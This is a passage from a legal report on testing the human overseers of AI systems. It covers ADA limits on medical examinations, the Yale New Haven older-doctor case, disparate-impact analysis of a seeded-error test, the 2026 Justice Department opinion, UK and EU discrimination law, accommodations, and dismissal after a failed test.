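An employer can still require a medical examination if it can justify doing so. The Second Circuit's *Conroy v. New York State Department of Correctional Services* (2003) explains the standard for that justification. New York's prison service required staff who returned from certain absences to bring a doctor's note with a general diagnosis. A prison officer with asthma challenged the policy, and the court agreed that even a general diagnosis could reveal a disability.

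The appeals court then defined business necessity. The need must be "vital to the business", such as keeping a workplace safe, and not just convenient. The examination or question must actually serve that need and be no broader or more intrusive than necessary. It doesn't have to be the only way to meet the need, but it must be reasonably effective. Neither side had produced enough evidence on these points, so the court sent that part of the case back.

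The court also allowed employers to apply a policy to a whole group without suspecting each member individually, if they have good reason to think that the group poses a genuine risk and that the policy reduces it. But an employer has to prove this with evidence about its own policy, and can't just cite a purpose that other courts have accepted.

In most jobs, an employer can more easily justify examining one employee than a whole group. Under the EEOC's guidance, the employer needs a reasonable belief, based on objective evidence, that a medical condition will impair the employee's ability to do the essential parts of the job or make them a "direct threat", meaning a significant risk of substantial harm to themselves or others. In one of the EEOC's examples, a tax auditor completes a third fewer audits than her colleagues, makes numerous mistakes, and tells her supervisor that her lupus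 medication makes it hard to concentrate. Her employer may ask her medical questions because it has evidence of both a performance problem and a medical cause.

A low score on the insurer's test is weak evidence of a performance problem, because some competent overseers will fail a 20-error test by chance, and it isn't evidence of a medical problem. The insurer therefore shouldn't send everyone who fails to a doctor. It has a much better case for doing so if an overseer also falls asleep at her desk, and Corada's *Employee Medical Examinations and Inquiries* mentions that situation. If she refuses to see the doctor, the insurer can still deal with her poor work as it would with anyone else's.

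### Regular medical tests for whole groups

The EEOC accepts periodic medical examinations without individual suspicion mainly in jobs that affect public safety, and only if they address a specific risk. A fire department may give its firefighters an eye examination every two years and a heart test every year. A police department may not routinely test its officers for HIV, because the diagnosis alone doesn't stop anyone from doing the job safely. An employer may not impose periodic alcohol tests on a lawyer who returns from treatment for alcohol abuse unless there is evidence that she would be a direct threat.

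The insurer's overseers are much more like the lawyer than the firefighters. A wrongly refused claim can do serious harm, but rarely within seconds, and the customer can usually appeal. Someone who remotely drives a heavy truck is closer to a firefighter. A nurse who reviews refusals of urgent treatment is in between, and her employer would need evidence that undetected illness among reviewers endangers patients.

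Routine screening also produces many false alarms. Suppose three of the insurer's 60 overseers have a condition that affects their work, and a screening test detects 80% of cases but wrongly flags 10% of healthy people. The test would flag about eight people, only two or three of whom have the condition. The insurer would hold sensitive and misleading medical information about five or six healthy employees, and it would struggle to show that the screening was no broader than necessary.

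If federal law required the examination, the ADA wouldn't prevent employers from giving it. Interstate truck drivers, for example, must have a medical examination at least every two years. A state law would protect employers less, because under the EEOC's *Appendix to 29 CFR Part 1630*, medical standards set by a state must also be job-related and consistent with business necessity. If a state required yearly cognitive screening for AI overseers, employers that complied could still face a claim under the ADA.

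The law treats some of Waymo's tests for remote assistants differently from others. A drug test isn't a medical examination if it checks only for current illegal drug use. A routine breath test for alcohol would be a medical examination, although an employer may ban drinking at work and test someone it reasonably believes has been drinking. An employer generally can't ask all its staff which prescription medicines they take.

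Whether the company's colour-vision test is medical depends on how it works. A specialist's eye examination is medical, but asking an assistant to identify a traffic light on the usual screen is probably a test of the job. The EEOC is suing the railway Union Pacific over a colour-vision test known as the "light cannon". Maatman, Adams and colleagues explain in *Minnesota Federal Court Denies EEOC Discovery Into Decade-Old Train Crash* that the railway adopted it after accident investigators recommended replacing its previous test, so an official safety recommendation doesn't necessarily protect an employer from being sued. The court has yet to decide whether the test is lawful, as its ruling of 30 November 2026 dealt only with requests for documents.

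### Drugs, alcohol and fatigue at nuclear plants

US nuclear plants check fitness for duty separately from the skills tested in reactor operators' licence exams. The NRC's fitness-for-duty rules, in 10 CFR Part 26, cover most people who can enter the sensitive parts of a plant without an escort, not just operators. Plants test for drugs and alcohol before they grant access, after certain accidents and when someone gives cause for suspicion.

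They also test at random, and the number of random tests each year must equal at least half the number of people covered. For the insurer's 60 overseers, that would mean 30 tests a year. If each draw included everyone, about 36 overseers would go untested in any one year. Random testing works mainly as a deterrent, because nobody knows when they will be tested.

The rules also rely on behavioural observation, so plants train staff to notice and report signs of impairment in their colleagues. This can reveal problems that a urine test misses, such as exhaustion or distress, but it depends on people's willingness to report someone they work with every day. It could also work badly in an office where nobody's mistake will cause a meltdown and colleagues compete for promotion.

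The NRC addressed fatigue mainly by limiting working hours. Under the limits it adopted in 2008, operators and certain other staff may work no more than 16 hours in any 24, 26 hours in any 48 and 72 hours in any seven days, with minimum breaks. A plant must also assess any worker who seems, or reports being, too tired to work safely.

The insurer could copy the limits on hours without the legal trouble of eyelid cameras, because a timetable isn't a medical examination. The limits would probably help, since the testers in Anthropic's study let dangerous commands through more often as their workload grew. The cause may be habit or haste as well as fatigue, but a cap on the number of files per shift would help with all three to some extent.

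### Constitutional limits on testing government employees

Government employers must also comply with the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches. In 1989, the Supreme Court decided two leading cases on workplace drug testing on the same day. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association*, it upheld federal rules that required railways to take blood and urine samples from crews after serious accidents, even without suspecting anyone in particular. The railways were private companies, but the amendment applied because the government required the tests. The Court decided that safety outweighed the workers' privacy, since an impaired employee can cause a disaster before anyone notices a problem.

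*National Treasury Employees Union v. Von Raab* concerned customs officers seeking promotion to jobs that involved intercepting drugs or carrying a gun. The Court upheld mandatory urine tests for them by five votes to four, even though only five of the 3,600 employees tested had positive results. It did not yet approve the tests for employees who handled classified material, because it was unclear which jobs that category covered. In 1997, in *Chandler v. Miller*, the Court struck down a Georgia law that required candidates for state office to take a drug test, because the state hadn't shown any real danger that would justify the requirement.

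These cases matter for federal agencies, which under Memorandum M-25-21 must assess the operators of high-impact AI. A seeded-error test is unlikely to raise a serious Fourth Amendment problem, because it takes no bodily sample and examines only work done for the employer. A urine test for every official who reviews benefit decisions would raise one, because an impaired reviewer doesn't pose the immediate physical danger that an impaired train driver does.

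### Yale New Haven Hospital's tests for older doctors

The most important pending case on competence and medical testing concerns Yale New Haven Hospital in Connecticut. Since about March 2016, the hospital has required only practitioners aged 70 or over to take an eye examination and a neuropsychological screening test to gain or renew their privileges (permission to treat patients there). Privileges come up for renewal every two years. The EEOC sued in February 2020, after a complaint from Irwin Nash, a doctor who had passed the tests.

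The agency's complaint, *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. Yale New Haven Hospital, Inc.* (2020), gives the results for the 145 people covered by April 2019. Eighty passed and 38 received a "qualified" pass. The hospital listed 14 as "borderline deficient", one as "deficient" and seven as having failed. The other five refused the tests and either resigned or changed their status.

So 22 people, or 15%, fell short. The hospital already evaluated all practitioners' skills every two years, so the tests may have found problems that its ordinary reviews had missed. But the complaint doesn't say whether any of those 22 had treated patients badly. And because nobody under 70 took the tests, we can't know how many 50-year-olds would also have fallen short.

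The EEOC claims that both tests are medical examinations under the ADA and that the hospital gave them without a sufficient reason. It also claims that the hospital interfered with the ADA rights of doctors who work for other employers, such as Yale's medical school, but need hospital privileges to do their jobs. The second claim could matter for AI oversight if, for example, a hospital required an outside company to screen the reviewers who check its AI system.

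The remaining claim falls under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, which protects workers aged 40 and over. The hospital chose people for testing by age alone, without any sign that their eyesight or thinking had declined. It defended the policy as "modeled on similar standards in other industries", according to HealthExec's *EEOC cries foul over ‘ageist’ physician policy at Yale New Haven*. That comparison has a weakness, since federal law requires airline pilots to meet medical standards but doesn't require hospitals to test older doctors.

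During the lawsuit, the hospital conceded that it had no evidence the policy increased patient safety, according to Bloomberg Law's *Yale Lacks Proof Testing Older Doctors Aided Safety, EEOC Says* (2022). The EEOC called this fatal to the hospital's defence and asked the court for permission to seek an early ruling on disability. The court refused, according to Bloomberg Law's *EEOC Loses Bid for Quick Win on Yale’s Testing of Older Doctors* (2022).

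In October 2026, the court cleared the case for trial by denying both sides' requests for summary judgment, which a court grants only when there is no genuine dispute about the important facts (Colvin, 2026, *Yale New Haven Hospital can't ditch lawsuit over age-biased physician test*). According to Employment Practices Solutions' *EEOC Lawsuit Against Yale for Age Discrimination Will Proceed* (2026), the parties agreed that age is the single greatest indicator of cognitive decline and that the decline can be hard to detect. They disagreed about whether the tests were "vital" to patient safety and whether they were too broad, which courts in Connecticut must ask under *Conroy*.

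The disability claims would require a trial on whether the tests help protect patients. The hospital's concession weakens its case, but it is difficult to prove that a test prevented an injury, and airlines can't easily prove it for their pilots' checks either. The hospital might instead try to show that the tests reliably identify doctors who can no longer practise safely, and that its regular reviews don't find them in time.

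On the age claim, the hospital has to show that being under 70 is a legitimate stand-in for the ability to practise safely. It argues that assessing older doctors individually is "impossible or highly impractical". This argument is slightly odd because the hospital already tests each of them individually and reviews everyone's work every two years. A better argument may be that ordinary reviews miss too many problems and testing doctors of every age would be wasteful. The court found real disputes about the age threshold's purpose, effectiveness and impact, so neither side can count on winning.

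The EEOC has had more success with Hennepin Healthcare in Minnesota, which had a similar policy for practitioners aged 70 and over. The agency investigated and concluded that the policy violated both laws, and the two sides settled, according to Open Minds' *Hennepin Healthcare System Settles EEOC Age Discrimination Complaint*. Because they settled, other employers can't learn from the case how a court would have ruled.

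An employer that uses medical tests can't easily avoid Yale's problem. If it tests only older staff, it risks an age discrimination claim. If it tests everyone, it removes that objection but must justify medical examinations of healthy 30-year-olds, which is harder under disability law. A seeded-error test avoids this dilemma if everyone takes it. If the insurer gave it only to overseers over 60, it would still risk an age claim, even though the test isn't medical.

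### Occupational health in Britain and Europe

British law has no direct equivalent of the ADA's rule for current employees. The Equality Act 2010 restricts health questions before a job offer, but after that an employer can generally ask someone to see an occupational health doctor if the contract allows it or the employee agrees. Data protection law limits what the employer may collect, because health information gets special protection. Tests for older staff are easier to defend than in the US, since British law permits even direct age discrimination if it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim.

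Practice varies within the EU, but many countries put an occupational doctor between the employee and the employer. In France, for example, the doctor tells the employer whether someone is fit for the job, and with what restrictions, but not the diagnosis. Age limits also need a good reason. In *Prigge* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice rejected a rule that made Lufthansa's pilots stop flying at 60, because national and international rules allowed them to fly until 65. The EU also bans most AI that infers workers' emotions, which could affect employers that use cameras to monitor their overseers.

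### Where an overseer test should stop

The insurer should test overseers on the kind of files they review at work and score only the errors they catch, the sound files they wrongly flag and the time they take. It shouldn't test anything the job doesn't require. Shawe Rosenthal's *Employers* describes a company that gave its staff a yearly test of "essential functions" and fired anyone who failed any part of it. The EEOC objected because some parts of the test weren't related to the job and the company had fired people who could do their work.

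The report on each overseer should also describe only how they did the work, as in "missed six of 20 errors, most of them missing documents." A comment like "shows signs of reduced attention" begins to sound like a diagnosis, and a manager who reads it may start treating the overseer as ill. The insurer shouldn't compare scores with those of people with dementia or ADHD, nor should it record heart rate, brain activity or eyelid movements during the test.

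Even if a proficiency test isn't a medical examination, a manager can ask prohibited medical questions when discussing a failed result. The manager may ask whether the overseer can do the job and how she is getting on, but not what impairments she has or what medication she takes. If she brings up a health problem or asks for an adjustment because of one, the employer may ask for relevant medical information, which it must keep confidential.

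Under this approach, the insurer often won't know why someone is missing errors. An overseer in the early stages of dementia might get more training, fail again and lose the role without anyone suggesting that she see a doctor. That would harm her, but customers would still be protected, because the insurer can take her off their files without knowing the cause.

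## Can a proficiency test be challenged as discriminatory?

In the United States, Britain and the EU, a test can be unlawful because one group fails it more often than another, even if everyone takes the same test and the employer meant no harm. American law calls this disparate impact, while British and EU law call it indirect discrimination. The employer can usually defend itself by showing that the test measures something the job requires, and a well-made seeded-error test should do so. During 2026 the US government has tried to make these claims much harder to win, but workers can still bring them.

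### The three steps of an American claim

The Supreme Court created the disparate-impact doctrine in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power, an electricity company, required a high-school education or a pass on a general intelligence test. Black workers met these conditions less often than white workers, and neither condition had much to do with doing the jobs well. The lower courts had found that the company didn't intend to discriminate. The Supreme Court still ruled against the company, because the Court read Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 as covering the consequences of employment practices as well as the motives behind them.

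Congress wrote disparate-impact liability into Title VII in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion critical of the doctrine, sets out the three steps of a claim. The worker must show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". (Disability law uses similar words for medical examinations, but courts apply a separate standard there.) If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with a smaller disparity.

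*Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975) shows how the second step can go wrong. Shortly before trial, a paper mill hired a psychologist to compare employees' test scores with their supervisors' opinions of them. The Supreme Court found the study inadequate because the supervisors had no clear standard for judging who was better and the results varied from job to job. The study also looked at experienced white workers, whereas the mill gave the test to new applicants, many of whom were neither experienced nor white. An insurer that checked its seeded-error test against managers' impressions of who is a good overseer would repeat the mill's mistake.

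An employer can't make up for an unfair test by later favouring the group it disadvantaged. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the pass rate for Black candidates on a written promotion exam was 68% of the rate for white candidates. The state then promoted a larger share of its Black candidates than of its white ones. The Supreme Court allowed the Black candidates who had failed to sue, because the law protects individuals and the exam had blocked them from promotion.

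### The four-fifths rule with 60 overseers

Suppose 40 of the insurer's overseers belong to one ethnic group and 20 to another. The seeded-error test is passed by 33 of the 40 (82.5%) and 11 of the 20 (55%).

The usual starting point is the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC and three other federal bodies adopted in 1978. Under their four-fifths rule, a group's pass rate generally counts as evidence of disparate impact if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. Here the ratio is 55 ÷ 82.5, or 0.67. Three more people in the smaller group would have had to pass to bring it above 0.8.

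The rule ignores sample size, so courts also ask whether the gap could be due to chance. A common method divides the gap by its standard error, using the overall pass rate of 73.3% (44 of 60):

z = (0.825 − 0.55) / √[0.733 × 0.267 × (1/40 + 1/20)] ≈ 2.27

If group membership were unrelated to the results, a gap this large in either direction would occur about 2% of the time. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples better, gives about 3%, and a more cautious correction gives almost exactly 5%. In 1977 the Supreme Court suggested treating a difference of more than two or three standard deviations as suspicious. Many courts now use two standard deviations, or roughly 5%, as a threshold, and the insurer's result is just past it.

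A court could therefore find a disparate impact, but if one more person in the smaller group had passed, z would be 1.90 and the gap would no longer be statistically significant. That person might have scored 15, one planted error short of the pass mark. The data are compatible with a true gap from about 3 to 52 percentage points. Under the guidelines, a large difference may not count if it rests on small numbers and isn't statistically significant.

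The insurer's lawyers would also ask how many comparisons someone made before finding this one. Five independent comparisons, each with a 5% threshold, have a 23% chance of producing at least one false alarm. But the insurer tests its staff every year, and a similar gap several years in a row would be harder to dismiss. Retesting the same people does add less evidence than testing new ones.

Passing the four-fifths rule doesn't rule out a finding of disparate impact either. In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), nearly all the police officers of each race had passed a hair drug test, so the ratio of pass rates was far above 0.8. A federal appeals court still found a disparate impact because the small difference was statistically significant across thousands of tests. A bank with 5,000 overseers could face a challenge over a gap in pass rates that wouldn't be statistically significant at the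 insurer.

### Validating a seeded-error test

If the worker proves a disparity, the next question is whether the test has been validated, meaning there is evidence that it measures something important for the job. The guidelines recognise three kinds of validity, which the Office of Legal Counsel lists with the paperwork for each. Criterion-related validity is a statistical link between test scores and performance at work. Content validity means the test is a representative sample of the work, and construct validity means it measures a trait the job needs, such as vigilance.

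The insurer probably can't show criterion-related validity. With 60 people, a correlation between test scores and later results must be at least 0.25 to be statistically significant. Scores on the British exam for mammogram readers, a carefully built test with years of data behind it, had a correlation of only 0.18 with cancer detection. For a correlation that weak to be significant, the insurer would need about 120 overseers. It would also need a reliable record of the real errors each of them had missed.

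Content validity suits a seeded-error test much better, because the job is to find errors in claims files. The federal appeals court for New York applies five requirements from its 1980 decision on a police exam. The employer must analyse the job properly and build the test with reasonable competence. The content must relate to the job and represent it fairly, and the scoring must usefully identify people who can do the job better.

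The insurer could fail to show that its test is representative even if the files are realistic. If 15 of the 20 planted errors concern disability claims and the smaller group mostly reviews travel claims, the test measures practice with disability claims. The mix of planted errors should reflect how often each type occurs in the overseers' work and how much harm it does.

The pass mark needs its own justification. Under the guidelines, it should normally fit what an employer can reasonably expect of competent staff. The insurer chose 80% without explaining why, and its lawyers would struggle to say why somebody who catches 15 errors is unfit while somebody who catches 16 is not. The test's low reliability also makes it hard to defend as necessary, because the scores depend so much on luck. Luck wouldn't explain a persistent gap between ethnic groups, though, since it doesn't favour one group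 over another.

Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, says in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that under the Civil Rights Act, the question for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires. A test built on seeded errors meets that standard better than a general reasoning test would, as long as the insurer has chosen the errors well.

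### Alternatives, and changing the test afterwards

An overseer who fails could propose an alternative in which everyone who fails takes a second test and only those who fail both are removed. That would spare most of the competent people who fail by chance, but it would also leave more weak overseers in the job, so the insurer could argue that it isn't equally effective. The argument would be more persuasive if the insurer had weighed the options before it saw the results.

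Throwing the results away after noticing the gap would be risky for the insurer under *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The city of New Haven discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better, and firefighters who had expected promotion sued. The Supreme Court held that the city had discriminated against them. An employer may discard results for this reason only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" for believing that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. Besides the gap in scores, the employer would need good evidence that the test wasn't job-related or that it had refused a better alternative.

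Lowering the pass mark for the smaller group would be intentional discrimination. The insurer has much more freedom before the test counts. It can run a trial, look for errors that confuse people for reasons unrelated to the job, and replace them for everyone.

### A test required by the state

An employer can be liable for using a discriminatory test even if the government requires it, as New York City's school board was in *Gulino v. Board of Education*. The state required teachers to pass the Liberal Arts and Sciences Test, an exam in general knowledge and reasoning. In the test's early years, more than 90% of white candidates passed, compared with roughly half of Black and Latino candidates. Some who failed had already been teaching in the city for years, and they lost their regular posts or had to work as substitutes for less pay.

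A group of teachers sued in 1996. In 2006 the appeals court dismissed the state's education department from the case because it wasn't the teachers' employer. The city's board was their employer, and it couldn't defend itself by saying it had followed state law, since Title VII overrides state laws that require discrimination. In 2012 a judge ruled that the exam was unlawful because nobody had properly shown that its content matched what teachers need to do their jobs.

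The board owed teachers the pay and benefits they had missed, in some cases for two decades, even though it hadn't written the exam or chosen the pass mark. Some individual awards exceeded $1 million, and by 2023 the expected total had reached about $1.8 billion.

In 2015 the same judge rejected the first test's successor but upheld a newer literacy test, which its designers had tied to the state's standards for teaching. A validated test can therefore be lawful even if groups score differently on it.

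If a state introduced an exam for AI overseers, an employer would be wise to ask for the validation evidence before removing anyone who failed. It could also ask the vendor to share the cost of any lawsuit. California's rules on remote drivers let the manufacturer design the assessment, so a manufacturer would have an even weaker defense than New York's school board. The situation would be different if Congress required the exam, because Title VII doesn't override other federal laws.

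### The Justice Department's opinion of June 2026

The federal government now rejects much of this approach. On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel advised the EEOC that the agency's disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional. The office argues that almost every job requirement affects some group more than another, so an employer that fears lawsuits has a reason to balance its results by race. It says that this balancing is itself discrimination and that the government may not push employers into it. Its main example is *Ricci*.

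The opinion reads the statute narrowly to avoid striking it down. Under this reading, tests, including aptitude and knowledge tests, are "presumptively job-related", and an employer need only show that a test is a reasonable way to serve a valid purpose. The worker must prove that the test, rather than external factors, caused the gap, and must identify an alternative that works as well at no greater cost. Disparate impact serves only to expose practices that probably reflect intentional discrimination.

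On this reading, the insurer's test would almost certainly be lawful, despite having an arbitrary pass mark and only 20 items. New York's school board might well have won too, since a general knowledge test for teachers has a plausible connection with teaching.

The opinion is hard to reconcile with parts of the law it interprets. The 1991 statute makes the employer prove that a test is job-related, but a presumption in the employer's favour removes most of that burden. In *Griggs* the Supreme Court connected the gap in test results with the inferior schooling that Black workers had received under segregation, which is clearly an external factor. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, former EEOC leaders published a rebuttal calling the opinion legally flawed and potentially misleading for employers.

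The opinion's best support is a Supreme Court decision, *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026). According to the opinion, the Court limited a part of the Voting Rights Act to circumstances that strongly suggest intentional discrimination, although Congress had written that part to prohibit certain discriminatory results. The Court could do the same to Title VII. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) notes that the opinion doesn't have the force of law, but predicts that its arguments will appear in future cases.

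### Are the guidelines gone?

As of early December, the EEOC doesn't appear to have published a final rule withdrawing the guidelines. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) explains that the agency is withdrawing them in two parts. It planned to issue a final rule in November 2026 that would withdraw the validation standards from January 2027. Withdrawing the record-keeping requirements takes longer because the public must have a chance to comment. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC sent a proposed withdrawal to the White House for review in October.

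In the meantime, employers must still keep the records that the guidelines require. The White House's regulatory office renewed its approval for collecting them in June 2026, and the approval now runs until 30 June 2029 (DirectEmployers, 2026). According to NT Lakis, the government's personnel office removed the guidelines from its own rules effective 31 July, but federal agencies must still use job-related and professionally developed selection procedures. This affects the agencies that have to assess operators of high-impact AI under Memorandum M-25-21, at least when they use the assessment to choose people for jobs.

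The EEOC has also stopped pursuing these cases. In September 2025 it told its offices to close every investigation based on disparate impact by the end of the month. Workers whose charges rested only on that theory received a letter allowing them to sue, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). A worker now has to find a lawyer and a statistician without the agency's help, which is a serious obstacle in a case about 60 people, though less so when thousands of teachers can sue together.

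None of this prevents private lawsuits, because the statute hasn't changed. As the National Law Review article notes, withdrawal removes employers' accepted method of defending a test but leaves them open to the same claims. Judges may keep using the guidelines' validation principles, which rest on decades of research and case law. An insurer that stopped validating its test in 2026 could have to defend it in court in 2029, possibly under a different administration, without any validation evidence.

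State law can be stricter. New Jersey adopted rules in December 2025 that cover the disparate impact of selection procedures and automated decision tools, according to Clark Hill, another law firm. An Illinois bill would add disparate-impact protection to the state's human rights law. An insurer with overseers in several states would probably find it simplest to validate one test to the strictest standard.

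The Justice Department's opinion doesn't cover age. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), older workers can challenge a test that everyone takes if they fail it more often than younger workers. But the employer has an easier defence, because it only has to show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

### When nobody knows why a group fails

Under Britain's Equality Act 2010, a worker must show that a rule or practice puts their group, and them personally, at a particular disadvantage. British law has no four-fifths rule for measuring that disadvantage. The employer must then show that the rule or practice is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. EU law has much the same structure.

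The leading case on tests is *Essop v Home Office* (2017). Home Office staff had to pass a general skills assessment to be promoted to certain grades. Ethnic minority candidates passed at 40% of the white candidates' rate, and older candidates passed at 37% of the younger candidates' rate. The probability of the ethnic gap arising by chance was about one in a thousand, but nobody knew its cause.

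The UK Supreme Court held that the claimants needed to show only that the assessment put their group at a disadvantage and that each of them had failed it. It rejected the Home Office's argument that they also had to identify why the group did worse and show that they had failed for the same reason. The employer could still show that a claimant had failed for an unrelated reason, such as not preparing or not finishing.

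This is almost the opposite of the Justice Department's approach to causes. The insurer's British overseers wouldn't have to explain why 11 of 20 passed in one group and 33 of 40 in the other, although a tribunal might well want more evidence than 60 results. The insurer would still have good reason to find the cause, since it can't easily fix or justify a gap it doesn't understand.

A test can survive a discrimination challenge in Britain despite a large gap in results between ethnic groups. Doctors who wanted to become GPs (family doctors) had to pass the Clinical Skills Assessment, in which they saw actors playing patients while an examiner watched. A 2013 analysis by Aneez Esmail and Chris Roberts found that among UK-trained doctors, the odds of failing at the first attempt were about 3.5 times as high for ethnic minority candidates as for white candidates, after adjusting for written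 exam results. The British Association of Physicians of Indian Origin (BAPIO) challenged the assessment in court, unsuccessfully.

In *BAPIO v Royal College of General Practitioners* (2014), the High Court accepted that the college's exam put South Asian candidates at a disadvantage but ruled that it was lawful. Patients need GPs who can conduct a consultation safely, and the judge considered the exam a proportionate way of checking that they can. The judge also warned that the college should now act on the differences in results between groups and could lose a future case if it didn't.

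An insurer would have a weaker defence than the college. A GP who misjudges a patient can cause a death, while most wrongly refused claims can be put right on appeal. The college also gave candidates several attempts before they failed for good. The insurer removes people after one failed attempt, which makes its test harder to defend as proportionate.

### Adapting the test for disabled overseers

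Under disability law, by contrast, one person can challenge a test without statistics about a group. The Americans with Disabilities Act requires a test that screens out someone because of a disability to be job-related and consistent with business necessity. The employer must also provide reasonable accommodation, meaning a change that gives a disabled person a fair chance, unless it would cause undue hardship.

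Test results should reflect the skill being tested, not an impaired sensory, manual or speaking ability, unless the job requires that ability. In an EEOC example, someone tells the employer before a written test that dyslexia prevents them from reading. The employer should usually offer another format, such as an oral test, unless the test is meant to measure reading.

An overseer of claims has to understand documents, so the insurer can keep documents in the test. But it should let a blind overseer use the same screen reader as at work, and check that the software can read every planted error. The overseer can't find an error that appears only as a red mark on a scanned form. Other people may need larger text, more breaks, a quiet room or a sign-language interpreter for the instructions.

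Requests for extra time are harder to decide. If the insurer's overseers can normally spend as long as they need on a difficult file, a strict time limit tests something the job doesn't require, and the insurer should extend it for someone whose disability slows their reading. But if a remote assistant has to respond to a car within seconds, speed is part of the job, and the company can insist on a time limit that matches the real one.

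An accommodation changes how someone takes the test but not the standard they have to reach. The insurer can require 16 catches from everyone if it can justify 16. Before each test, it should explain what the test involves and invite overseers to ask for adjustments, since someone who doesn't know that it includes scanned images can't ask for a different version. If a person reveals a disability only after failing, a retest with the right adjustment is an easy way to check whether the first score reflected their skill.

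British employers have a similar duty to make reasonable adjustments, which can extend to the format of a test's questions. In *Government Legal Service v Brookes* (2017), an applicant for a trainee lawyer's post who had Asperger's syndrome asked to give short written answers instead of multiple-choice ones. The employer refused, and she failed the test, which measured how candidates would make decisions at work. The appeal tribunal upheld her claim because the employer could have tested the same ability in another way. Her compensation was only £860, but the employer had to defend the test through two rounds of litigation.

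## What can an employer do when an overseer fails, and what say does a union have?

Suppose one of the insurer's overseers catches 15 of the 20 planted errors, one short of the pass mark, and has no discrimination claim. If she works in the United States, the insurer can probably dismiss her immediately. In Britain, Germany or France, it would have to justify the dismissal, and one score on a 20-item test would rarely be enough. If a union or works council represents her, the insurer may have had to negotiate before giving the test.

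### Dismissal after one bad score

Most private employees in the US work at will, so their employer can dismiss them at any time for any reason that isn't illegal. Even a mistaken reason is usually enough. The insurer needn't show that its test is reliable, that 16 is a sensible pass mark or that the overseer had any training. Montana is the exception, since it generally requires good cause after a probation period. In other states, an individual contract, or sometimes a staff handbook, may give employees more protection. Union contracts usually allow dismissal only for just cause, and an arbitrator would probably ask whether the overseer knew what was at stake and whether the insurer had treated other people with the same score the same way.

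California's SB 947 bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely mainly on one, a person must corroborate the decision with other relevant information, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). Employment Practices Solutions' *No Robo Bosses (SB 947)* (2026) explains that this information must come from outside the system and that the law takes effect on 1 July 2027. If the insurer's software marks the test and triggers her removal, someone may have to look at her past files first, although a program that only counts caught errors may be too simple to fall under the law. That reviewer could be just as inclined to accept the software's result as any other overseer.

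Government employees with tenure have more protection. In *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985), the Supreme Court held that a public employee who can be fired only for cause must first get notice of the charges, an explanation of the evidence and a chance to respond. One of the two men in the case was a bus mechanic whom a school board had fired for failing an eye test. The hearing before dismissal can be brief if a fuller one follows. Even a brief hearing could help a tenured official who operates a high-impact AI system, because she could point out that one of the errors she supposedly missed was debatable.

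British law treats lack of capability, which includes skill and aptitude, as a potentially fair reason for dismissal. An employment tribunal asks whether the employer had reasonable grounds for thinking the employee couldn't do the job, and whether it followed a fair procedure, which normally means a warning and a real chance to improve. The insurer's grounds look weak, since by its own statistics about half the people who fail a single test are competent. Employees currently need two years' service to bring an ordinary unfair dismissal claim, but from 1 January 2027 they will need six months.

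An employer can sometimes dismiss someone after a single failure. In *Taylor v Alidair* (1978), the Court of Appeal upheld an airline's dismissal of a pilot after one bad landing that damaged the aircraft. The court reasoned that a few jobs require such high skill, and a small lapse in them can have such serious consequences, that an employer needn't wait for a second one. Driving heavy trucks remotely might be such a job, but reviewing claims almost certainly isn't. The pilot had also made a real mistake with passengers on board, which is stronger evidence than a missed item in an exercise.

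Germany's main dismissal law covers employees with more than six months' service in workplaces with more than ten staff. The employer needs a reason connected with the person, their conduct or the business, and usually has to warn a poor performer first. In 2008 the Federal Labour Court considered a measure similar to an overseer's error rate. A mail-order company had dismissed a packer who made about three times as many mistakes as her colleagues. The court accepted that a much higher error rate over a long period can suggest that an employee isn't working as well as she could. But it didn't treat the ratio as decisive, and a lower court had to consider the circumstances and the harm the mistakes caused.

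That comparison would be difficult for the insurer. In the earlier example, 50 overseers miss 15% of errors and ten miss 30%. The average is 17.5%, so even the weak overseers miss only about 1.7 times as many as the average. They may still be bad at a job where missed errors hurt people, but the insurer would have to argue from the consequences rather than the ratio.

In France, an employer can dismiss an employee for professional inadequacy if it has a real and serious cause based on verifiable facts. It must have told the employee beforehand how it would evaluate them, and it must help employees adapt as their jobs change. An adjuster whom the insurer turned into an overseer with an hour's training could reasonably argue that the insurer had caused the failure.

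| Employee | What the employer needs | What usually comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Private sector, most US states | Any reason that isn't illegal | Nothing, unless a contract or statute requires it |
| US public sector, with tenure | Cause under civil-service rules | Notice, the evidence and a chance to respond |
| Britain, after the qualifying period | A fair reason and a reasonable decision | A warning and a chance to improve |
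| Germany, where the dismissal law applies | A justified reason | A warning, and a hearing of any works council |
| France | A real and serious cause | A meeting, and training if the job has changed |

The insurer's policy removes an overseer who fails from the role but needn't end her employment. Moving her back to ordinary claims work protects customers just as well as dismissing her, and does much less harm if the score turns out to be wrong. But a British employer that cuts her pay or status in the move without a contractual right to do so breaks the contract, and she may be able to resign and claim unfair dismissal. German employers must consider suitable vacant jobs and reasonable retraining before dismissing someone.

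Speed matters most in the first few days after a failed test, while an overseer who may be missing errors still has files to review. In *Loudermill* the Supreme Court suggested suspending an employee with pay if keeping her at work would be a significant hazard, and that would work almost anywhere. The insurer could be gentler and have a colleague check her files until she takes a second, longer test.

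### Testing people who already have the job

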